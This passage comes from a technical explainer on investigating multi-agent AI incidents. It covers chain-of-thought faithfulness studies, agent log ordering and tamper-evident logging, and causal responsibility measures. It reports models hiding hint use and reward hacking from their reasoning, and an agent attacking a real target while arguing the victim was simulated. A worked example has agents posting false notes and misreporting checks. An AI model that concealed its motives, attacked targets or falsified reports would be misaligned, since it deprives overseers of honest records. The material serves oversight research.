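Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used pairs of multiple-choice questions that differed only in a hint. The hints ranged from innocent ones, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, to less innocent ones, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

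A second experiment used training environments in which models could earn a high score by following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six environments they mentioned this in their reasoning text less than 2% of the time. An investigator reading that text would have found an argument for the wrong answer and no sign of the real incentive.

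*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) questions what the hint test measures, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint may lead a model to recall different facts, which it writes down and uses to reach its answer. The text then leaves out what prompted the change but correctly gives the steps that followed. The tests used small open models and general-knowledge questions, so it is unclear how far the results apply to agents. Still, a message from another agent can act as a hint, so an investigator should check the transcript for what the agent had read before it changed course, and not expect the reasoning text to mention the message.

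Models trained to reason at length may also be more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a comparison in which three such models were substantially more faithful than models without that training, though the comparison tested only one kind of hint. The survey also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) defines as how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of an agent's actions. Reasoning text that omits a hint might still reveal a plan to delete a database. A low score on the hint test therefore gives investigators more reason to distrust the text about motives than about plans.

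In the AISI experiments on long tasks, the share of runs with an attack that contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. In the remaining runs, the text doesn't show whether the model never considered the harm or considered it without writing about it.

### How training can change the text

Developers can also make reasoning text less informative by accident. During training, a grader scores a model's attempts, and the scores determine which behaviour becomes more likely. Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for gaming the grader instead of doing the task accidentally covered the model's reasoning text.

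Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

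Anyone judging this run by its reasoning text would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer, when they had probably become more common. Training can therefore make a model mention fewer shortcuts without making it take fewer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The text was still of some use, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts even at the end. But an investigator can't treat a fall in admissions between two model versions as evidence of better behaviour without knowing whether the grader ever saw the reasoning.

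Avoiding that mistake does not remove the problem. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other possible causes, including pressure from monitors and reasoning in a model's internal states that never becomes text. Training on the final answer alone may also change the reasoning, because the same model writes both. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

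### Why investigators still use it

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so when a hard task has many steps that depend on one another, it usually has to write down intermediate results to use them later. An agent that spends hours working out how to break into a server will therefore tend to leave much of its plan in writing. That text is less helpful for establishing the agent's motives. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* distinguishes the steps a model took from the influences on its behaviour, and an agent might have to write out how an exploit works but never write why it picked that target.

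The agent also wrote the text before it knew how the action would turn out, so the text can't be a story invented later to fit the result. It can still be a justification the agent constructed for something it was already inclined to do.

Reasoning text can distinguish runs that look alike in the log. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%. When Opus 5 did not attack, it mainly wrote in its reasoning that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. When Mythos 5 did not attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create the accounts it needed. In either case, a log would show only that no attack took place. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that models giving practical reasons might attack more often where attacking was easier. Other researchers could test this by removing the obstacles.

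They acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either reasoning text or answers to questions, because both come from the model under investigation. They also say they could not have understood the incident without the reasoning text.

### Testing a stated reason

Suppose an agent's reasoning text says that a server is only a test copy, and the agent then deletes the server's files. An investigator can test whether that statement mattered by changing it and running the agent again:

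1. Restore the transcript, files and tools as they were just before the action, using a simulated environment if the action could do harm.
2. Let the agent continue several times from the original text. Models choose their words partly at random, so one run can't show how likely the action was.
3. Remove the statement, or replace it with one that says the server is live, and let the agent continue the same number of times.
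4. Compare how often the agent deletes the files.

The size of the effect is the difference between the two rates:

$$\text{Effect} = \Pr(\text{action} \mid \text{original text}) - \Pr(\text{action} \mid \text{edited text})$$

If the agent deletes the files in 18 of 20 original runs and 4 of 20 edited ones, the effect is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the statement probably contributed to the deletion. Testing an unrelated edit of similar length also helps, in case any change to the text alters the agent's behaviour.

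Researchers have used several versions of this test. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after losing half its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half, but if its answer reflects an inserted mistake, it was using the text.

An effect near zero is harder to interpret. The agent may have had another sufficient reason to act, or the deleted belief may also have been present elsewhere in its context, such as in a message from another agent. The agent may also write the belief again after the edit. An investigator therefore has to read the new reasoning as well as count the actions.

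Järviniemi and colleagues applied a version of the test to the agent's summary rather than its reasoning text. Adding facts that showed the maintainer to be real left the attack rate unchanged. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary that already had all 16 clarifications, the attack continued in 3 of 25 runs instead of all of them, an effect of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. So the agent could respond to the summary, but a prohibition affected it far more than evidence about the victim did. This makes it hard to sustain the simple explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. The belief may still have played some role, because Mythos 5 sometimes went on saying that the maintainer was simulated despite the clarifications.

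The researchers think the belief came partly from the agent's commitment to its task, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that he or she was not. In 90% of its answers it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's repository, although many human developers keep such files. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of simulation, although the date was correct. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument across the models, and every one favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue. Their suggestion that training rewarded this kind of reasoning is more speculative, since they lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model.

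A false belief can still cause an action, as the July agents' mistake about their scorer may have done. To find out, an investigator would have to remove the belief from the agents' notes and reasoning and see whether they still behaved the same way.

Editing an agent's reasoning and rerunning it to see what changes is difficult with a whole group. If the edit changes the agent's next message, the other agents' recorded replies no longer fit, and the investigator has to rerun those agents too. Each additional agent adds random variation, so the comparison is most reliable for the first action after the edit. The investigator also needs the original version of the model and its raw reasoning text. If the scaffolding stored only a summary of the reasoning, the investigator has no original passage to edit.

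## How are the logs of many agents joined into one sequence of events?

To judge whether one agent's message misled another, an investigator has to know what the second agent had read before it acted. Each transcript lists one agent's actions in order, but an incident with several agents leaves several transcripts, plus the logs of the servers they used, and the investigator has to work out how entries in different files relate. The obvious method is to sort every entry by its timestamp.

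### Why clock times are not enough

Each computer stamps events with its own hardware clock, and these clocks drift apart. Synchronisation brings servers to within perhaps a millisecond of each other, according to a Packt book on distributed tracing. Without it, the errors can be much larger. Paice (2026), in *Opentelemetry*, combined records from a mainframe and a Linux machine whose clocks differed by about 26 seconds, and a transaction that had taken 56.5 milliseconds appeared to last more than 26 seconds. The display software has a setting that shifts the times until they look sensible, so an investigator should check whether the displayed times are the recorded ones.

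Even perfect clocks would not be enough to establish whether one agent's action influenced another's. Suppose one agent posts a warning at 14:00:00 and another deletes a file at 14:00:05. The warning could have influenced the deletion only if the second agent read it during those five seconds, and the timestamps don't show whether it did. The investigators who traced the July agents' messages in August 2026 had even less information, since the transcripts gave no times for individual actions.

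### Lamport's happened-before relation

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that does not use clock times. He treated a system as a set of processes, each with its own sequence of events, that communicate by sending messages. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, in three cases:

1. Both events belong to the same process, and a comes earlier in it.
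2. One process sends a message in event a, and another process receives it in event b.
3. Some event c lies between them, so that a → c and c → b.

Lamport reads a → b as meaning that event a could have affected event b. If neither a → b nor b → a holds, the two events are concurrent, and neither could have affected the other. Concurrent events can happen an hour apart, as long as no chain of messages leads from one to the other.

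The happened-before relation (→) gives only a partial order, because some pairs of events, called concurrent, have no order. A timeline in a report has to list concurrent events in some sequence, and that part of the list is arbitrary. Lamport showed how to produce such a list with a single counter per process. Each process raises its counter between events and attaches the value to every message, and a receiver raises its own counter above the value it receives. If a → b, then a has the lower number. But a can also have the lower number when the two events are concurrent, so an investigator cannot tell from these numbers alone whether a could have influenced b.

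In a group of AI agents, each agent is a process, and its events are its tool calls and the messages it sends and reads. A message should count as received when it enters the model's context, not when it reaches a mailbox, because a model can't respond to text it hasn't been given. Even then, happened-before shows only possible influence, since an agent may read a message and ignore it. It narrows the list of messages that could have mattered, but an investigator needs other evidence, such as a rerun with a message removed, to find out which ones did.

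### Vector clocks

Fidge and Mattern independently found a way to recover the whole partial order in 1988–89, according to *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026). Their method, the vector clock, gives each agent a list of counters with one entry for every agent in the group. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) sets out the rules for agent i with clock V:

- For each event of its own, including sending a message, the agent adds 1 to its own counter, V[i].
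- When it sends a message, it attaches the whole list.
- When it receives a message, it adds 1 to its own counter and raises every other counter to the message's value if that is larger:

$$V[j] = \max(V[j],\ V_{\text{msg}}[j]) \quad \text{for all } j \neq i$$

To compare two events, an investigator compares their lists entry by entry. V(a) < V(b) means that no counter in V(a) is larger than its counterpart in V(b) and at least one is smaller. Then:

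$$a \rightarrow b \iff V(a) < V(b)$$

If each list has a larger counter somewhere, the events are concurrent.

Each counter in an event's vector clock is the number of one agent's events that could have influenced that event. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) uses this to check rules while language-model agents are running. Every message carries a vector clock and the sender's latest known values, so a monitor can test what information could have reached an agent before it acted.

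### A worked example: three agents vote on a deletion

Agents A, B and C vote on deleting a database, and two approvals are enough. A approves and, in the same step, posts a false note that a backup exists. B reads the note and then approves. C approves without having read anything from A or B.

| Event | Clock (A, B, C) | How the clock reaches this value |
|---|---|---|
| A approves and posts the note | (1,0,0) | A adds 1 to its own counter |
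| B reads the note | (1,1,0) | B adds 1 to its own counter and takes A's 1 from the note |
| B approves | (1,2,0) | B adds 1 to its own counter |
| C approves | (0,0,1) | C adds 1 to its own counter |

A's approval precedes B's, because A's list, (1,0,0), is no larger than B's, (1,2,0), in any position and is smaller in the second. C is concurrent with both A and B, because their lists are larger than C's in the first position and smaller in the third. So A's note could have influenced B's vote but not C's, and neither A nor B could have learned from C.

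Clock times could easily have been misleading. Suppose B's clock was slow, and the three computers stamped the approvals at 14:00:05 for A, 14:00:02 for B and 14:00:09 for C. Sorting by time would put B's approval before the note that B had read, and would make C look like a late voter who followed the other two.

After the deletion, B reports that it checked the backup itself, but the log contradicts this. A check between reading the note and approving would have required a tool call, which would have added an event and made the clock of B's approval (1,3,0). B also didn't check before reading the note, because its counter was still at zero then. This reasoning holds only if the scaffolding, not the agent, keeps the counters and counts every tool call.

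An investigator who believed B's overstated claim would count A's note and B's check as two separate sources for the backup, when B had only A's word. The causal order alone does not show which of the three approvals caused the deletion.

### How tracing software links the records

Developers of ordinary software use distributed tracing more often than vector clocks. Tracing software gives each incoming request a trace identifier and records every piece of work on it as a span, with its own identifier, a start time and an end time. When one program calls another, it passes along the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span. The called program records that span as the parent of its own. Analysis software can later assemble all the spans into a tree, even if the programs' clocks disagree.

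OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the contents of these spans. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating an agent, calling an agent and executing a tool. They treat the contents of a span that records a call to an agent as follows.

| Content | Whether software should record it |
|---|---|
| Type of operation and model provider | Always |
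| Agent's name, identifier and version | When available |
| Conversation identifier | When available |
| Identifier of a database or document collection the agent used | When applicable |
| Name of the model that responded, and token counts | Recommended |
| Messages to and from the model, system instructions, tool definitions | Only if the developer turns this on |

The last row matters most to an investigator. The conventions leave out message content by default, partly because it is likely to contain sensitive information, so a standard trace can show that one agent called another but not what the first agent told the second. Even when content recording is turned on, software may shorten the messages.

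A guide from Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, recommends that the calling agent record the span for the call and the called agent record its own work under its own name. The handoff then appears as an explicit link in the trace. If a developer forgets to set an agent's name, Honeycomb's timeline labels that agent's work "Unknown".

The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, which added a span for whole workflows. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that it had made no official release from there by 21 August. Investigators who combine traces from two companies may therefore find different fields, or the same information under different names.

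### Influence that leaves no link

A trace records calls between agents. If a coordinating agent asked A, B and C to vote, the trace would show one parent with three children. It would not link A to B, because A never called B but wrote a note that B later read.

Lamport described an early form of this problem. Someone makes a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a second. The system may put the friend's request first, because the phone call happened outside it. No method that uses only the system's own events can recover the right order.

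AI agents can pass information to each other in many ways that their traces don't link. One agent can save a file, fill a cache or edit a web page, and another can read it hours later in a different trace. The traces may contain both tool calls, but nothing in them connects the two. The July agents' messages in directory names are an extreme case.

A channel missing from the logs can reverse a finding. Suppose C had read A's note in a shared file, but nobody had logged the read. If the logs included it, C's clock would be (1,0,1) at that point and (1,0,2) when C approved, so A's approval would precede C's instead of being concurrent with it. An investigator needs only one recorded message to show that A could have influenced B, but needs a complete record of what C read to show that A could not have influenced C.

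When a known service stores the files that agents share, version numbers can link one agent's write to another's read. *Token Coherence* (2026) proposes a system in which a central authority numbers each version of a shared document when an agent saves it. The system is meant to keep agents' copies up to date efficiently, but an investigator could use the same numbers. If A wrote version 3 and the log shows C reading version 3, C could have learned from A. Version numbers would not help with a channel that nobody has thought to monitor, so investigators also have to search the agents' tool calls for places that more than one agent used.

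### PeerReview: logs that partners and witnesses can check

Vector clocks are reliable only if the software that keeps them is reliable. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks in which some computers might falsify their own records. Each computer logs the messages it sends and receives, along with its software's other inputs and outputs.

The log uses a hash function H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Finding different data with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice. If entry k has sequence number s, type t and content c, its hash is:

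$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, s_k \,\|\, t_k \,\|\, H(c_k))$$

The symbol ‖ joins pieces of data end to end. Each hash includes the one before it, so a change to an old entry changes every later hash. This makes the log a hash chain. PeerReview then works in four steps:

1. The sender logs a message, signs the sequence number and hash of that log entry, and attaches the signature. It has now committed itself to everything in its log up to that point.
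2. The receiver checks the signature, logs the message with it, and returns a signed hash from its own log as an acknowledgement. It can't log a message that an honest node never sent, because it would have no valid signature for it.
3. Both nodes forward the signatures they have collected to witnesses, a small set of nodes assigned to watch each member of the network. The witnesses request the log entries between signatures and check that they form a single chain. This catches a node that shows different logs to different partners.
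4. A witness starts a trusted copy of the node's software, the reference implementation, from a saved state. It feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs with those in the log. Any difference is proof of a fault.

If a fault affects an honest node through some chain of messages, every honest node will eventually have proof against at least one faulty node involved, or will suspect it indefinitely. The system never produces proof against an honest node. These guarantees require, among other things, that every faulty node has at least one honest witness. A node that does not answer can only be suspected, since it might be slow or disconnected.

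Haeberlen and colleagues applied the system to a network file system, an email system and a system for distributing data to many computers. If the system provides full guarantees, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits the network to some hundreds of nodes. The system can support much larger networks if a small chance of missing a fault is acceptable.

### Which guarantees carry over to AI agents

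The signatures and the hash chain would also work for AI agents, since they do not depend on how a sender produces its messages. In the voting example, B's log would contain A's signature on the note, so A's operator could not deny that A posted it, and B could not have made it up. Witnesses could also detect whether A showed B and C different versions of its log.

The signing keys would have to be kept where the agents couldn't access them. Otherwise, an agent that controlled the software around it, as some of the July agents did, could sign anything.

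PeerReview's replay check does not carry over to language models. It assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, but language models choose their words partly at random. Many services let a developer fix the seed of the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes this as making the same result only "more likely". An honest agent could therefore fail the check, and PeerReview would lose its guarantee against false accusations. Investigators can still rerun an agent many times to estimate how likely an action was, but this can't prove that a log is false.

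PeerReview compares a node with a program that defines correct behaviour, but an AI agent has no such reference implementation. Another copy of the same model shows only how that model tends to behave. If the model usually approves a deletion after reading that a backup exists, the copy will approve it too, and a witness comparing the two will find nothing wrong, even if the approval was a mistake.

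Investigators could still replay the ordinary code around the model by feeding it the model's recorded replies and checking that it ran the requested tools and counted two approvals before it deleted the database. The replies would then be outside inputs, which PeerReview does not verify either. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Only evidence from outside the station's log, such as other stations' readings or a satellite image, could expose the error. A's note about the backup is the same kind of statement, so investigators would check it against the storage service's list of backups.

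### What a hash chain proves

A hash chain shows whether anyone has altered the entries since an outsider recorded a hash of them. Without that outside copy, anyone who controls the entire log could change an entry and recompute all the later hashes, and the new chain would look as valid as the old one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders must still trust the operator if the log is kept within the operator's own systems, and it proposes publishing hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) similarly combines local hash chains with periodic blockchain records.

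None of this shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. A chain would preserve A's false note just as it would a true one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making a coding agent's scaffolding falsify its own log. In 14 runs the scaffolding left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The scaffolding's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

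Logs can also omit events without any tampering. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, as released. When the model sent several tool calls at once, or a call with an unacceptable argument, the scaffolding rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the saved logs showed that events were missing.

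Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that signatures and hash chains cannot rule out omissions. For example, an agent might send two emails with permission, or it might send those two and a third without permission, which it leaves out of its log. The log is the same in both cases and every signature on it is valid, so no test of that log alone can tell the cases apart.

A receipt from another component can narrow the gap. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes a wrapper between the agent and its tools that signs a hash of each call's inputs and results. These receipts cover every call that goes through the wrapper, but not calls the agent makes by another route.

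### Comparing two records of the same run

Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the scaffolding. They built a second log outside the scaffolding. One part records all traffic between the scaffolding and the model, and another records which processes start and which files change. A program then compares the two logs. Entries found only in the outside log suggest omissions from the scaffolding's log, and entries found only in the scaffolding's log suggest that something was added or changed.

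In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before running anything. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. That number fell to one only after they had seen those logs and extended the exceptions, so the strictest test is the better guide to false alarms.

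They also had a program change the output of a failed software test to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the traffic log also showed a pass. The other part of the outside log had recorded the test's exit code, a number that signals whether a program succeeded or failed, and this exposed all 11 changed results.

These tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, each with a single agent. The outside log also could not detect a change to the text of a run's last tool result, because the scaffolding never sends that text back to the model. For a group of agents, investigators would want the same kind of outside log of the messages between them, but Dai and colleagues did not test this.

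A second record may reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. In an example constructed by Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three external emails, but the mail gateway's log shows four from the same account. The agent might have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, or a person who shared the account might have sent it. To tell which, the auditor needs a further record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program.

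### Linking each claim to logged evidence

Even with trustworthy logs, investigators must connect an agent's statements to particular entries. A report may cite a real document and come with a genuine log, yet the citation may belong to another run or an older version of the document. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a receipt to bind a claim to its evidence. The receipt contains a hash that covers the claim's exact words, the passage it relies on, the version of the source and the steps that led to the claim.

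When parts were swapped between runs to test the receipts, the verifier detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions. A citation plus a separate log exposed 18% of claims moved from one run to another. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23%, and the combined receipt exposed 99%. The tests assume that the recording software records events truthfully, so a receipt adds nothing if the log was false from the start.

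A valid receipt also doesn't mean that the passage supports the claim. The simplest support check that Hu and colleagues tried ignores one-letter words and accepts a claim if at least half of its remaining words appear in the passage. B's statement "I checked that a backup exists" would pass when linked to A's note "A backup exists", since two of its four remaining words match. On 384 pairs of claims and passages, this check accepted 32% of the unsupported claims, while a stricter one that looked for conflicts accepted 7%.

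Inspecting the result of a task is often the simpler way to check a claim about it. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) compared ways of deciding whether an agent had finished. Trusting the agent's report led to 21 false completions in 56 trials, monitoring its calls and the health of the service led to 14, and checking the actual state when the agent reported led to one. In trials with a fault, monitoring led to 47 false completions, compared with 37 from trusting the report, so a log full of successful calls is weak evidence that a task succeeded. After an incident, checking the state works only if it hasn't changed since the agent reported or if someone saved a copy.

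Sometimes evidence is missing. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) specifies what evidence each type of claim needs and withholds a verdict if any of it is absent. It reproduced the results of a manual audit on 1,392 existing records. On 30 new transactions, it distinguished between complete evidence, a missing final record, and private data that nobody had made available.

Zhao likewise allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. Before looking at the evidence, an auditor must set the rule for reaching a verdict and name the records and who writes them. In the voting example, the complete log of B's tool calls contains no check of the backup, which contradicts B's claim that it made one. If a storage fault had destroyed part of that log, the claim would be undecidable, because the lost part might have recorded the check. A's claim that a backup exists has to be tested against a different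 record, the storage service's list of backups at the time of the vote.

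## What counts as the cause when several agents contributed?

Agents A, B and C all approved deleting a database, although only two approvals were needed. The logs show that B had read A's false note about a backup and that C had read nothing from A or B. Whether any one approval caused the deletion still depends on what "cause" means.

### The but-for test

Lawyers use the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause of some harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If only A and C had approved, both approvals would pass the test, because the deletion needed two. But all three agents approved. If each decided independently, the deletion would have gone ahead without any one of the approvals, so none of them is a but-for cause, although together they clearly caused the deletion. A method that must name one decisive agent therefore cannot give a correct answer in this case.

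In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern describe the same problem in an election. Each of the six winning votes is a but-for cause of a 6–5 victory, but no single vote is a but-for cause of an 11–0 victory. Under this test, no agent counts as a cause when more agents take part than the harm required. This could happen often in teams of AI agents, because they may run on the same model and make the same mistake.

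The test also fails when one event causes an outcome before another event can. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause, yet most people would say that she broke the bottle. Similarly, if two agents send commands to delete a folder, the first command to arrive removes it but is not a but-for cause, because the second would have removed it anyway.

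### Structural causal models and actual causes

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Exogenous variables stand for background conditions that the model does not explain. Each of the other variables, called endogenous, has an equation that fixes its value from the rest. In the vote, let A, B and C equal 1 if the agent approves and 0 if it refuses, and let D equal 1 if the software deletes the database:

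$$D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A + B + C \geq 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To work out what would have happened if A had refused, an analyst replaces A's equation with A = 0, keeps the other equations and solves them again. The replacement is called an intervention and is written A ← 0. The equations therefore have to hold in situations that never occurred, which a log does not cover.

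In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. Their definition applies the but-for test to a slightly altered version of the situation. If B had refused, A's approval would have decided the outcome, so A's approval is an actual cause of the deletion. By the same reasoning, B's and C's approvals are also causes.

Formally, let M be the model, u the values of its exogenous variables and φ the harm. X = x, where X may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

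1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is some other value x′ for X, and some set of other variables W with values w, for which

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi$$

3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The formula means that in model M with background u, setting X to x′ and W to w prevents the harm. The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

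The definition has several versions, which differ in the values W may take. The 2001 version allows values that W did not actually have, so the analyst can suppose that B refused. As a safeguard, it requires that the harm still occur in the altered situation when X has its actual value, even if the analyst returns any of the variables outside W to their actual values.

That safeguard was too weak. In a counterexample, one person loads a second person's gun, the second person never fires, and a third person shoots a prisoner with a different gun. Under the 2001 version, loading the unused gun is a cause of the death. Halpern and Pearl tightened the safeguard in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) then replaced it with a simpler rule, under which an analyst may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values.

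Which approvals count as causes depends on the version of the definition. Under the 2015 rule, the analyst can't suppose that B refused, so A's approval alone is not a cause of the deletion. Any two approvals together are a cause, so each approval is part of a cause. Under all three versions, a but-for cause is a cause. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, so an investigator who calls something an "actual cause" should name the version used.

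The versions also agree about Suzy and Billy, provided the model includes a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it, the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw is a cause and his is not. For two agents that sent the same delete command, a server log showing which command removed the folder would supply the corresponding variable.

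The vote is small enough to check by hand, but larger cases may not be. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under the 2015 version, so no known method is fast on every large model. An investigator with thousands of logged events has to choose a few of them to model.

### Degree of responsibility

Under the 2001 definition, a voter in an 11–0 election is as much a cause as a voter in a 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern added a number that distinguishes them. If X = x is a cause of the harm, its degree of responsibility is

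$$\text{dr} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the harm depends on X alone. An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0, and a but-for cause has k = 0 and a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, research has found that the measure matches, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility.

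### The vote with and without B's false report

An investigator who believed B's report that it had checked the backup itself would treat B's approval as B's own decision. In that model, if A refuses, 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 approvals remain, so the deletion still happens. If B refuses, A's vote becomes decisive, because there are two approvals with it and one without it. One other vote has to change before A's is decisive, so k = 1 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The three agents are interchangeable in this model, so B and C also get 1/2.

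B's log contradicts the report. To find out whether A's note persuaded B, the investigator could rerun B with and without the note. If B always approves with the note and never without it, the model needs the extra equation B = A, where A = 1 now means that A approved and posted the note.

If A doesn't act, B doesn't approve either, which leaves 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 approval, too few to pass. A is now a but-for cause, with a degree of 1/(0 + 1) = 1. Changing only B's vote (1 + 0 + 1) or only C's vote (1 + 1 + 0) still leaves 2 approvals. B therefore becomes decisive only if C also refuses, and C only if B refuses despite the note. Each requires one other vote to change (k = 1), so both stay at 1/2.

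| Agent whose act changes | Approvals left if B decided independently | Degree | Approvals left if B followed A's note | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| C | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |

An investigator who believed B's report would therefore miss that A's false note was the only but-for cause. Although the report is about B's conduct, its error would make A's note look like one of three equal contributions.

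Reruns of a language model will seldom give such clear-cut results. Suppose B approves in all 20 runs with the note and in 4 of 20 without it. Then there is roughly an 80% chance that B's approval depended on the note and a 20% chance that B would have approved anyway. A's expected degree of responsibility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9. Chockler and Halpern see no difficulty in attaching probabilities to degrees of responsibility in this way.

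A report should not present these numbers as percentage shares of the harm, because in the second model they add up to 2. They also don't show how many of the responsible groups an agent belongs to. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which players 1 and 3 are together responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. Each of the three players has a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs.

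The paper proposes a measure based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among players. A simple version for the vote is to list every order in which the three agents could change their actions and count how often each agent's change is the one that prevents the deletion. If B decided independently, each agent gets 1/3. If B followed the note, A gets 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. These shares add up to 1 and separate A from the others more sharply.

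### What the agent knew

Degree of responsibility takes no account of what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, the degree of blame, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected its action to have, given its beliefs beforehand:

$$\text{db} = \sum_{s} \Pr(s) \times \text{dr}(s)$$

An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible. In a published example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the one with live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

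Suppose the harm in the vote is the permanent loss of the data, which requires both a deletion and no backup. B knew that A had approved but not how C would vote. Suppose also that B, after reading the note, put the chance of no backup at 10% and the chance of C approving at 50%. If there was no backup, B's degree of responsibility would be 1 if C refused and 1/2 if C approved. If there was a backup, it would be 0. B's degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2) = 0.075.

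An investigator might object that B should have checked. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented danger to patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero when judged by what the doctor believed, but high when judged by what the doctor ought to have known. If the investigator thinks B had a duty to find out that there was no backup, that judgment alone changes the 10% to 100% and raises B's blame tenfold, to 0.75.

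B's transcript can show what information B had, but the probabilities are harder to get because agents don't normally record them and asking B afterwards is unreliable. The measure also leaves out the agent's intentions and the alternatives open to it, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgement, so a low score for B would not settle whether B behaved acceptably.

### Blame when each component has a specification

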